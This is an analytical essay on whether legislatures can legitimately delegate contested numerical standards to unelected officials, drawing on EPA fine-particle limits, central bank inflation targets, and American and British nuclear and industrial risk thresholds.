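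The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on this point in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that a statute need not specify how much of a harm is too much. He also rejected the appeals court's suggestion that the EPA could repair the law by adopting a stricter principle of its own, because if Congress had unlawfully given away its power to legislate, the agency could not fix that by choosing how much of the power to use.

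The justices also held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. As Scalia describes it, the agency finds the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowers it to provide a margin of safety, and sets the limit there. Regulators consider costs later, for example when they decide what equipment new factories must install. Congress had therefore chosen the goal and told the agency to choose the level without considering costs. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer suggested that the right level could depend partly on how much of a particular risk the public ordinarily tolerates.

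This arrangement is awkward for a pollutant with no known safe level. The agency sets the limit above zero, since zero would be impossible to meet, but it cannot use cost to justify the level it chooses. In practice it points to the evidence on health effects, which becomes less conclusive at very low concentrations. How much doubt to tolerate when people may be dying is partly a question of value, though it looks like a scientific one.

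### The limit for fine particles

Fine particles, found in soot and smoke, are at most 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and contribute to heart attacks and asthma. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that states must keep the yearly average concentration, measured over three years, within the national limit. If an area exceeds the limit, the state must draw up a cleanup plan. The EPA has made five decisions about this limit since 1997, and each has led to a lawsuit.

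| Year | Yearly limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | The dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | Businesses and three states called the delegation unconstitutional, and lost in 2001 |
| 2006 | 15 (unchanged) | Scientific advisers had wanted 13 to 14, and in 2009 a court found the EPA's explanation inadequate |
| 2012 | 12 | Manufacturers sued and lost |
| 2020 | 12 (unchanged) | The advisers split, and several groups sued |
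| 2024 | 9 | Businesses and 25 states sued, and lost in the appeals court in 2026 |

Limits do not always become stricter. EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists an hourly limit of 0.08 parts per million in 1971 and 0.12 in 1979. According to Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023), the two limits are hard to compare because the earlier one covered a wider group of chemicals.

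The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) describes the last two decisions on fine particles in detail. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, some scientific advisers wanted to keep the limit at 12 because they thought the evidence linking particles to deaths was still too uncertain. Others wanted to lower it, citing studies that found harm in places already below 12. The administrator sided with the first group.

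President Biden's EPA reopened the question in 2021. New studies had appeared, and the agency had also dismissed the whole advisory committee and appointed a new one. This time all the advisers agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a limit of 8 to 10, while a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. The administrator chose 9, the middle of the majority's range, rather than 10, the only number in both ranges.

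The law stayed the same between the two decisions, but the evidence and the people weighing it both changed, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the move from 12 to 9. The appeals court doesn't try to separate them, and it gives "an extreme degree of deference" to the agency's evaluation of scientific data. An administrator who presents a judgement about acceptable harm as a reading of the studies is therefore safer in court than one who openly defends it as a value judgement.

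The second Trump administration first planned to replace the new limit, then in November 2025 asked the appeals court to strike it down. The EPA now argued that it had skipped a thorough review in 2024 and should have considered costs. The court refused in June 2026, relying partly on *Whitman* to reject the argument about costs.

On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026). Shapiro and Burrus support the request in *Amicus Brief*, arguing that the EPA relied on a selective review of recent science and ignored whether the limit was attainable. They write that wildfire particles account for 44% of the pollution nationwide and that many parts of the country cannot comply.

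Nearly thirty years of decisions about the particle limit have produced limits that lasted for years at a time and that courts enforced, even though people kept disagreeing about the number. Both sides have mostly accepted that the EPA should choose it, and have fought about whether the agency followed the rules. A legislature can therefore delegate a contested number without the system breaking down. But the EPA is an executive agency, and its critics can hope to win the next presidential election, so the particle limit is much weaker evidence that people would accept a contested number from officials whom no president could remove.

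### When the legislature is stuck

The strictest form of the settled-preferences condition would forbid a legislature from delegating any contested question, even to an executive agency. If legislators could not agree on an answer themselves, the decision would be left to private companies. Without a public limit on soot, for example, the owners of factories and power stations decide how much soot people breathe, and the public has not agreed to their choices either. A public body would need broad agreement before it could act, while the companies deciding in its place would not. AI companies that choose their own safety thresholds are in a similar position.

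Delegation can solve this problem only if enough legislators share the same goal, because a legislature must still pass a law to create an agency or give it a new task. Suppose three factions in a legislature can each block a law. They want pollution limits of 8, 10 and 14, and without a law pollution will stay at 30. All of them would prefer any of the three limits to 30, but each may hold out for its own. They can break the deadlock by letting an agency choose the limit, as long as each expects it to pick a number between 8 and 14. If the third faction instead wants no limit at all, it will block the agency too.

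The Clean Air Act passed at such a moment. The Senate approved its version in 1970 without a dissenting vote. Congress last overhauled the law in 1990, but the EPA has been able to keep revising its limits under the old instructions. This helps if most people still want clean air and Congress merely cannot agree on details. It would be a problem if the public had changed its mind, because the same deadlock would stop Congress from changing the mandate.

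A supporter of Schoenbrod's principle could answer that legislators fail to agree partly because they can hand the problem to somebody else, and that they might compromise if they had to vote on numbers. Congress has sometimes set the numbers itself. The 1970 law required carmakers to cut certain exhaust emissions by 90%, and in 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations. These examples weaken the claim that legislatures cannot choose levels, but they don't show that Congress could do it for every pollutant and keep each number up to date.

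### An agency under elected control

Tucker's condition is milder than the strict rule because it applies only to independent agencies. His defenders can therefore reply that when the legislature is stuck on a contested question, an executive agency can decide it instead of private companies, and voters can then punish the president for the agency's choices.

The fine-particle case supports this reply, because the EPA has acted without new legislation and elections have changed who controls its choices. But the reply requires Congress to have given the agency a broad mandate at some point, and an old mandate may not cover a new danger. *Administrative States*, an article in the Texas Law Review, warns that the Supreme Court has been narrowing what agencies may decide while giving presidents more control over them.

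Executive control also brings back the problem of credible commitment. *Administrative States* observes that each new election endangers what the previous president achieved through the agencies. A company deciding whether to install filters that will last twenty years has to guess who will win the next five presidential elections.

Procedural requirements can slow these reversals. The EPA must give reasons for a new limit and invite public comment, and judges check whether it has done so. The limit of 9 was still the law more than a year and a half into an administration that opposed it.

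The limit was having little effect, however, because the EPA had not decided which areas exceeded it, a step required before states have to draw up clean-up plans. *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court found the delay illegal and gave the agency until early 2027. The agency appealed (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). Courts can more easily stop an unwilling government from repealing a limit than make it apply one.

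An executive agency is therefore a good answer to the charge that Tucker's condition leaves contested questions to private companies, but it is a poor substitute for commitment. This weakness matters more when a later government can't undo the damage. If one administration is lax about soot, people will fall ill and some will die, but the next can tighten the limit and the air will clear. The next administration may not be able to correct laxity about a risk of permanent catastrophe, because the catastrophe may already have happened.

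## The case that settled preferences are not enough

Tucker would give an agency full independence only for a goal that people broadly and stably share. Some critics think this condition is too weak. People may seem to agree on a goal only because nobody has argued with them about it. Officials pursuing a popular goal may also have to choose between groups of citizens in ways that no voter approved. Both complaints apply even to central banks, the standard example of an agency with an agreed goal.

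### Policies without losers

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought agencies could correct market failures when some people gain and nobody ends up worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. He thought elected politicians should decide policies that take from some people to give to others. He did not want a majority to control market rules as well, because it would change them to suit its short-term wishes, harming the minority and eventually itself.

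Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, recognizes that decisions in one field affect others. An environmental rule may destroy jobs, for example. When the side effects are large, he wants politicians who answer to voters to resolve the conflict openly. In Germany, the economics minister could overrule the cartel office and allow a merger, but only after obtaining the opinion of a separate commission. Ministers rarely used this power because they had to do so publicly.

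Policies without losers are hard to find. Suppose a common European standard for toys saves exporters €10 million a year and shoppers €5 million, but costs one small manufacturer €3 million. The net gain is €12 million, but the manufacturer is worse off, so this is not a Pareto improvement. It would become one if the exporters paid the manufacturer €3 million. Somebody has to decide whether they should pay, which is a decision about distribution.

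Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept Majone's principle but think that few policies meet it. They place policies on a scale from efficiency to redistribution. Technical safety standards and court rulings on property are at the efficient end, and spending programmes are at the redistributive end. Interest rates come close to the efficient end, but Follesdal and Hix note that central banks are independent because governments need to be trusted, and that people can still lose from their decisions. They think the reasons for acting at once may sometimes outweigh the damage to trust, and that elected politicians may be better placed to make that choice.

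### Preferences that nobody has contested

*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, by the political scientist Moravcsik, responds to the complaint that voters have too little influence over the European Union. Moravcsik argues that voters don't care much about most of what the EU does, and that more elections would not overcome this apathy because national governments control what voters do care about, taxes and public spending.

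Follesdal and Hix answer that apathy may result from the lack of elections. People form opinions about policy partly by hearing parties argue about it. A voter who has never heard a politician attack a policy has little reason to form a view of it, or even to notice that there is an alternative, so her silence is poor evidence that she agrees with it.

They also argue that matching policy to current opinion is not enough, because people may change their minds. A benevolent ruler might give people exactly what they want this year, but nothing would make him or his successor do so next year. They think institutions must reliably respond to people's preferences, and that the preferences that matter are those people have had a chance to form or revise through political argument.

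An organized opposition also lets people who dislike a government's policy vote for its rivals while remaining loyal to the political system. Follesdal and Hix argue that the European Union offers no such rivals, so people cannot easily separate disliking its policies from disliking the Union itself. Tucker has a similar fear about central banks.

The euro crisis changed Majone's view of European agreement. In 2005 he thought the European Central Bank's problems of legitimacy were manageable, because anyone could compare its results with the inflation statistics. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), he writes that European elites had for half a century presented integration as benefiting everyone, and that the crisis made its drawbacks obvious even to inattentive citizens. In 2011, according to reports he cites, Ireland's budget plans went to Germany before the Irish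 parliament had seen them. Public hostility replaced what he calls the "permissive consensus" of earlier decades. That consensus is a good example of an agreement that lasted only while people didn't see its drawbacks, although Majone's evidence is about European integration as a whole, and people could resent the rescue terms while still wanting stable prices.

Follesdal and Hix partly concede a weakness in the argument from contest when they write that debate does not always improve opinions. If one party called for 2% inflation and the other for 4%, many voters would probably side with their own party, but this would not prove that they had disagreed beforehand.

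Tucker has a partial answer too. He wants central bankers to decide by majority vote, one vote each, after discussion. He argues that this helps public debate by revealing where the central bankers disagree. It does, but they mostly disagree about how to reach the goal, whereas an opposition party can argue that the goal is wrong.

### A legislature that keeps in practice

The political theorist Leah Downey goes further in *Our Money* (2024). She would object to a legislature leaving policy to officials even if the public had thoroughly debated and accepted the goal. Under her alternative, iterative governance, the legislature knows it has power over policy and regularly shows it. She argues that states can employ experts without being ruled by them only if elected representatives keep using their power to direct policy. She concludes that the economic benefits claimed for independent central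 banks don't outweigh the harm to democracy.

A legislature that leaves a subject alone for decades may also lose the ability to deal with it, because few of its members or staff will understand it well enough to propose changes. Congress passes a defence policy act every year, but the Federal Reserve's mandate dates from 1977. The youngest Americans who could vote for the Congress that wrote that mandate are now in their late sixties.

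Tucker agrees with part of this. He says the legislature's main job after delegating is to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal the arrangement, and he would like legislatures to revise central bank mandates more often. But frequent revisions would weaken the commitment. Majone suggests that overruling an agency should be hard enough to keep the agency independent, but not so hard that it loses legitimacy.

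Majone contrasts the Bundesbank with the European Central Bank. An ordinary majority in the German parliament could have changed the law that made the Bundesbank independent, so in the long run the bank had to stay broadly in line with what elected politicians wanted. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty, which can change only if every member state consents. One government can therefore keep the arrangement in place after most Europeans have turned against it.

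### What a mandate leaves open

Van 't Klooster has a different worry, about the choices central banks must make even when their target is settled. A law that fixed the inflation target at 2% would still leave officials to decide how fast to return to it from, say, 6%. Central banks bring inflation down by slowing the economy, so doing it in one year rather than three protects people with savings but probably leaves more people out of work. The effects of monetary policy are also hard to predict, so officials have to decide which mistake they would rather risk.

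These choices became more visible after the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks began quantitative easing, creating money to buy government bonds and other assets. The purchases raised asset prices, and rich people own more assets. Van 't Klooster cites a Bank of England estimate that the poorest tenth of British households gained about £3,000 in wealth, while the wealthiest households gained £350,000 on average. The Bank's researchers also found that the percentage gains were broadly similar across households. Whether the policy made Britain more unequal therefore depends partly on whether gains are measured in pounds or percentages, and the Bank's mandate does not specify which measure to use.

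The European Central Bank's purchases of company bonds strongly favoured carbon-intensive industries. The bank also asked some governments to deregulate their labour markets in return for its support. Few people who wanted stable prices in the 1990s can have had either policy in mind.

According to van 't Klooster, Tucker answers that elected governments have the final responsibility for these effects. If quantitative easing makes homeowners richer, a government can tax them. Tucker would also have central banks buy as little as their goal requires. If they buy private assets at all, he would have them spread the purchases over as many sectors as possible and choose individual assets by formula.

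This limits favouritism, but the formula can still favour some industries. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to what is on the market helps the industries that borrow most, some of which are heavy polluters. Van 't Klooster also thinks Tucker's narrow role for central banks depends on two disputed assumptions: that governments should mostly leave financial markets alone, and that they can achieve most economic goals through taxes and spending without the central bank's help. Social democrats and environmentalists who want stable prices as much as anyone may reject both.

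Tucker concedes more for emergencies. He thinks a central bank should consult elected politicians before doing something that is legal but that the public and legislators had never remotely contemplated, and that the European Central Bank should have done so. A central bank that is often in an emergency will therefore often need political guidance. *The crisis of long-termism* makes a related point about independent bodies in the European Union, which claimed authority because they could look further ahead than politicians. It argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated now that they govern through one emergency after another.

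### Who chose the number

New Zealand was the first country to adopt an inflation target. In a television interview in April 1988, its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said he wanted inflation of around 0 to 1%. A 1989 law required the finance minister and the governor of the central bank to agree on a target and publish it. Their first agreement set a range of 0 to 2%. Later agreements changed the range to 0 to 3% in 1996 and 1 to 3% in 2002.

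In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target. The Labour government kept that power when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and the Treasury must restate the target every year. It chose 2.5% at first, and 2% on a different price index from late 2003. The two main parties agreed on low inflation before the delegation, but they did not agree on who should control interest rates until 2000, when the Conservatives stopped opposing the Bank's independence. Tucker suggests that left-wing parties have more reason to create independent central banks, because voters suspect them of being soft on inflation. He adds that such a bank lasts only if people in general benefit from it.

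In 1978 the US Congress passed a law setting goals of 3% inflation by 1983 and zero by 1988, provided that pursuing zero did not interfere with the law's employment goals. Inflation in 1988 was about 4%, and the inflation goals fell out of use. In July 1996 the Federal Reserve's policy committee privately discussed 2% as a long-run aim, and its chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked the members to keep it to themselves. The Fed announced the 2% goal in January 2012 without a vote in Congress. In 2020 it decided to aim for 2% on average, allowing inflation to exceed 2% for a while after falling short. It dropped that approach in 2025, again without new legislation.

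| Place | Who chose the number | What politicians must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1990 | Finance minister and central bank governor, by agreement | Reach a new agreement |
| Britain, 1997 | Treasury | Write the central bank a new instruction |
| United States, 2012 | Central bank | Pass a law |
| Euro area | Central bank | Amend a treaty, with every member state's consent |

In the euro area, national voters are even further from the choice of inflation target. Social Europe notes that Italians cannot choose their own target because they share a currency, and defends this with the argument from credible commitment. But the central bank's governing council set a numerical definition of "price stability" only after Italians had agreed to share the bank.

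Britain's arrangement is strong evidence that an elected politician can choose the inflation target without undermining the commitment to low inflation. After the government announced the Bank of England's new powers in 1997, investors sharply reduced the inflation they expected over the following years, even though the Treasury could change the target every year. This doesn't fully satisfy Downey, since a minister rather than the legislature restates the target, but it shows that the Fed didn't need to choose its own.

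### What the public knew about it

Most people know very little about inflation targets. *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations* (Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues, 2015) surveyed managers of New Zealand firms after 25 years of inflation targeting and found that they were generally unaware of the central bank's objectives and poorly informed about recent inflation. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans. Telling people the Fed's inflation target changed their inflation forecasts about as much as having them read the Fed's policy statement. Telling them the target would have had much less effect if most of them had already known it and believed in it.

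People do dislike inflation, though. *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (Stantcheva 2024) surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that their main reason for disliking it was a belief that wages don't keep up with prices. Respondents shared the central bank's goal of low inflation, but they typically did not connect inflation with any benefit, such as lower unemployment, so many saw no tradeoff in reducing it.

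It isn't a serious problem in itself if the public doesn't know the exact target an agency uses. Airline passengers don't know what rate of engine failure regulators allow, and they would be right to leave that to somebody else. The settled-preferences condition is harder to meet when people don't know what meeting the target would require them to give up. If they oppose inflation because they think stopping it has no downsides, they may change their minds when the central bank causes a recession to stop it.

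The Bank of England has long asked a better question in its survey of public attitudes, which is whether people would rather have higher interest rates to keep inflation down, or lower interest rates and faster-rising prices. More people have usually chosen higher interest rates. This is some evidence that people still agree on wanting low inflation when the question mentions a drawback, but the test is mild because it doesn't mention unemployment.

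### When inflation was too low

Lawrence Summers objected that the case for independence weakens when inflation is too low. He also told Tucker in 2017 that people had once thought monetary policy was largely technical, but that it now raised questions elected politicians normally decide, about exchange rates, cooperation with the government's budget and which borrowers should get credit.

Low inflation also reopened the question of how high the inflation target should be. Central banks fight recessions by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Suppose interest rates are normally 1 point above inflation. With 2% inflation, the normal rate is 3%, so the central bank can cut by about 3 points. With 4% inflation, it can cut by about 5 points, which is roughly what the Fed has done in a typical recession. A higher target may therefore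 save jobs in the next recession.

But raising the inflation target also redistributes wealth. With 2% inflation, a payment of $100,000 due in ten years will buy what about $82,000 buys today, but with 4% inflation it will buy only what about $68,000 buys today. Raising the target after two people have signed a fixed-rate loan therefore transfers wealth from the lender to the borrower.

In 2017 a group of economists that included Joseph Stiglitz asked the Fed to consider raising its inflation target above 2%. Neither main party took up the idea. Experts were openly arguing about the target, so the public's silence on it can hardly count as a settled preference for 2%.

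Tucker has an answer to Summers that doesn't depend on whether inflation is high or low. A president who controlled the creation of money could pay for his plans without asking the legislature for taxes. The resulting inflation would work like a tax on everyone who held money. Keeping that power away from the president therefore protects the legislature's control over taxes. A committee of Congress could hold the power instead, or the country could return to the gold standard. But Tucker doubts modern voters would tolerate the swings in output and jobs that gold would bring.

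This is a good argument for keeping monetary policy away from the president, but it is no reason to let the central bank choose the target. Tucker's own rule is that the legislature should set a clear objective after a public debate, and the Fed's 2% inflation target does not meet it.

### High inflation as a test

High inflation returned to rich countries in 2021. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and British prices by 11.1% in the year to October. The Fed raised its interest rate from almost zero to more than 5% in under a year and a half. In the Bank of England's survey, people dissatisfied with the Bank outnumbered satisfied ones in 2022 for the first time since the survey began in 1999.

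Public agreement on the goal of stable prices held up well when inflation rose. People were angry with central banks for letting prices rise, which suggests they wanted stable prices, and no large party in either country campaigned for permanently higher inflation. But American unemployment stayed low while inflation fell, so voters never had to show how many jobs they would give up for stable prices.

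In 2018, a Labour-led government in New Zealand added employment to the central bank's goals. A National-led government removed it in December 2023, after inflation had peaked above 7%. Both governments kept the inflation target at 1 to 3%, so the parties could accept the same target while disagreeing about how much employment to give up to meet it.

President Trump's campaign against the Fed also tests whether settled preferences are enough. During 2025 he repeatedly demanded large cuts in interest rates, at one point to 1%, although inflation was still above the Fed's target. He then tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. But he did not ask Congress to abandon the goal of stable prices, and he claimed that there was no inflation, which suggests he thought voters still cared about it.

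Trump's demands for lower interest rates fit the textbook temptation that central bank independence is supposed to resist. Some of his supporters may have wanted only cheaper mortgages, which would appeal to many people with no view on monetary policy. Their support would show that the public had changed its mind about inflation only if people still wanted lower rates after hearing that prices would rise faster. But the demands do show that broad agreement on stable prices does not include agreement that the president should not interfere with the central bank.

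### How to tell agreement from silence

Tucker tries to answer the problem of silence with what he calls a robustness test. He asks whether people in each of several political traditions, including conservatism, liberalism and social democracy, have their own reasons to accept an independent agency that meets his criteria, and he finds that they do. Van 't Klooster considers this the most interesting philosophical idea in the book, but he thinks it shows only that people might accept independent central banks after deliberating, not that they have deliberated or would in fact agree.

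A better test is to look at how easily somebody could have changed a policy that nobody changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target is as likely as not to reflect a settled preference. If it does, it has a 95% chance of surviving for twenty years. If it doesn't, its chance of surviving depends on how hard it is to change, and is 30% where a minister can change it by letter and 90% where change requires a new law. The probability that the preference is settled, once the target has survived, is

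0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × chance of surviving if unsettled)

This comes to 76% in the country where change is easy and 51% in the country where it is hard, so an observer learns almost nothing from twenty quiet years in the second.

British chancellors from both main parties have restated the 2% inflation target every year since 2003, although any of them could have changed it. That is much better evidence of agreement than inaction by Congress, where most bills fail whatever the public thinks. But it is evidence of agreement among politicians, not voters. Follesdal and Hix note that national parties have colluded to keep European integration out of domestic elections, and parties might do the same with an inflation target if they all found the subject awkward.

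Showing that voters agree on a level would require someone with a real chance of being heard to argue for a different one, and voters to learn what they would give up under each. If support then remained broad in every large party for some years, it would be reasonable to call the preference settled. The wish for stable prices comes close to passing this test, but the choice of a 2% inflation target rather than 3% or 4% has never really been tested, because no large party has offered voters the alternative.

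When parties won't debate the question, researchers can ask a deliberative panel, a group of citizens chosen by lot, to hear the case for several levels before judging. This avoids the problem that voters copy their party. But its members then know far more than the people they represent, so their verdict shows what the public might think after a proper debate. A government that relied on the verdict would still have to hold that debate.

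Inflation is a favorable test case because people can live through too much of it and then vote with that experience in mind. They cannot learn how much risk of a catastrophe to accept in the same way.

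## How nuclear and industrial regulators decided what is safe enough

Voters have little experience of reactor accidents, but engineers still have to know how strong to make a reactor. In the 1980s, unelected officials in the United States and Britain wrote down how large a yearly chance of death they would allow. By then, researchers had tried to find out what the public would allow, some by studying the risks people already ran and others by asking them.

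### Risks that people already run

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. If he was right, accident statistics show what the public accepts. Starr therefore compared the death rates from activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity with dollar estimates of each activity's benefits.

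He reported three patterns. People seemed willing to run risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose an activity, such as skiing, than when they had no choice. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to judge risks against the death rate from disease, because car travel became almost universal as its risk fell to about that level.

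Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary activities depended on only four points, and Starr had not estimated a benefit for one of them, natural hazards. Without that point, the exponent was about 6. The two fitted curves also cross, so accepted voluntary risk is not a constant 1,000 times accepted involuntary risk at the same benefit.

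Starr had found the same cubic relationship in miners' pay, with accident risk rising as the cube of the hourly wage. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe job. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk.

The estimates of benefit were even less reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by working out how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility companies and got no more than about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk from electricity by a factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen add that Starr gave proper warnings about his results, but others left them out when citing him.

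The main problem, which better statistics would not have solved, is that people can put up with a risk without consenting to it. A miner may take a dangerous job because the mine is the only employer in town, or because nobody has told him how dangerous it is. Otway and Cohen point out that people respond to the risks they perceive, which may differ from the actual risks recorded in the statistics. They also report that smaller American coal mines had more accidents than larger ones and generally paid less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that miners were fairly paid for accepting danger.

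People who live downwind of a power station have even less choice, since they breathe the smoke whether they accept it or not. A regulator who treats their exposure as consent will use past neglect to justify further neglect.

Trial and error may also work for road deaths, which number thousands every year, but not for an accident that a country expects once in 10,000 years.

### What people say when asked

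In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risk and benefit of each of 30 activities and technologies. The participants then judged how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable.

The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. After they had adjusted each risk to an acceptable level, the more beneficial activities had the higher acceptable risks. They therefore agreed with Starr that a greater benefit justifies a greater risk, but not that society had already found the right balance. If they were right, accident statistics overstate the risk that people would accept.

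Fischhoff and Slovic's team also asked about nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people run it voluntarily, whether they understand it and how much they dread it. These characteristics helped predict how much risk the participants would accept. In a follow-up study, League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' answers closely followed the number of people each technology killed in a normal year. The League members and students seem to have been thinking partly about what a very bad year would be like.

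Surveys also have weaknesses as evidence of consent. The participants belonged to one civic organization, and they could ask for safer cars or power stations without paying for them. Starr distrusted gut feelings as a guide to policy, and when a newspaper columnist criticized his work, he wrote back to warn against "policies drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain". Dread is a poor guide to how many people a technology will kill, but it may still be a good reason to prefer one technology to another, just as someone might reasonably pay more to avoid a slow death than a quick one.

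Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the psychology and political science on both methods and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk, though regulators were already trying to set one.

### The American safety goals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, state publicly what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's members serve fixed terms, but Congress approves its budget, so it does not meet Tucker's definition of an independent agency.

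The NRC consulted fairly widely. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and began a trial of the goals in 1983. Some of the earliest proposals came from the industry. The NRC's history of the goals covers work by the reactor company General Atomic and the Electric Power Research Institute, which Starr had founded, before it reaches the commission's own proposal. Starr also published a "pragmatic proposal" for nuclear risk criteria, which Fischhoff later listed among many attempts to set a standard.

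The commissioners adopted the final goals in August 1986, less than four months after the Chernobyl disaster. They set two numerical limits. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the total risk of death from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

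Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit for prompt deaths was about 1 in 2 million. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths was about 1 in 500,000. The NRC reasoned that such a small added risk would give people living near a plant no special cause for concern.

This resembles Starr's use of everyday death rates as a yardstick, and it has the same weakness. It equates a death from radiation with a death on the road, but the League members had put nuclear power at the top of their list even though they knew that cars kill people every day. So the NRC was predicting how people ought to feel about the added risk. Nobody had shown that most Americans did feel that way, or that they would have chosen 0.1% over 1% or 0.01%.

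Two commissioners attached separate statements. James Asselstine wanted more emphasis on containment buildings that would hold if a reactor melted down. Frederick Bernthal thought the policy left out too much. He pointed out that the goals ignored the number of people living nearby, so a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet them. A plant that gives each neighbour a 1-in-2-million chance of death each year meets the goal whether it has 1,000 neighbours or a million, although the average number of deaths rises from 0.0005 a year to 0.5.

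Bernthal also complained that the final version left out the trade-off between safety and cost. An earlier NRC draft had offered "preliminary views" on both the acceptable level of risk and that trade-off. The commissioners published an acceptable level of risk but removed much of what they had written about cost.

The NRC cited the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 as its authority. The act gave it the single mission of adequately protecting public health and safety in the civilian use of nuclear power. Congress did not define adequate protection, just as it had not defined an adequate margin of safety for air pollution. The NRC presented the goals as its own policy and did not claim that the public had agreed to 0.1%.

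Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, notes that the 1986 statement was not a regulation but influenced several regulatory decisions, mainly about when to order safety improvements at existing plants. NRC (1998) records that in June 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the statement's goals to define "how safe is safe enough", an instruction that the policy statement does not contain. The commissioners thus used only an internal memorandum to turn a numerical target into the agency's answer to a question of value.

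### How Britain decided what was tolerable

Britain set its numerical risk limits after a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast. The hearings ran from January 1983 to March 1985. In *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, the inquiry's chairman, Frank Layfield (1987), found that the electricity company's safety criteria differed from those of the government's nuclear inspectors. He also thought the public had too little information to understand either set.

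The inspectors belonged to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992, quotes Layfield's recommendation that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He wanted HSE to publish a document so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Many experts disliked the idea. Some thought that ordinary people could not grasp such numbers, and others thought that a discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

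HSE published the document in February 1988, with comments due by 6 May (Hansard, 1988). The public therefore had three months to respond to a question that the government had already answered for Sizewell B when it approved the power station about a year earlier.

HSE defines a tolerable risk as one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it but still wanting it reduced where possible. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that they are prepared to take more or less as it is.

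| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should face | The highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily ran |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | A later public inquiry |
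| 1 in 1 million | Level below which there is no need to pay for further safety | Roughly the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE's limit for workers follows Starr's method, because HSE took the risk that miners and roofers already put up with as the most that workers in general will accept. HSE then argued that the public should face a risk at least ten times lower, since workers know about the danger and have some choice. That is a good reason for a lower limit, but it does not explain why the factor should be ten rather than three or thirty. HSE remarks that the resulting limit for the public happens to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

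A plant that meets these limits must still reduce its risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner has to pay for a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Above the upper limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the British law on major accident hazards) requires action almost regardless of cost.

Suppose a new cooling pump would prevent one death over its lifetime, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the pump only if it cost less than £2 million. British law gives extra weight to safety but does not specify how much. At the Sizewell inquiry, the nuclear inspectors suggested that an owner could be required to spend up to twice the benefit of a measure where the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times the benefit where the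 risk was high. On that basis, the owner might have to pay up to £4 million for the pump if the risk was low, or up to £20 million if it was high.

Parliament chose the words "reasonably practicable" in 1974, and officials have worked out what they mean in pounds. This gives officials a great deal of discretion over how much companies must spend on safety. The arrangement is still more open than a secret rule of thumb, because a company can challenge in court what it has to spend.

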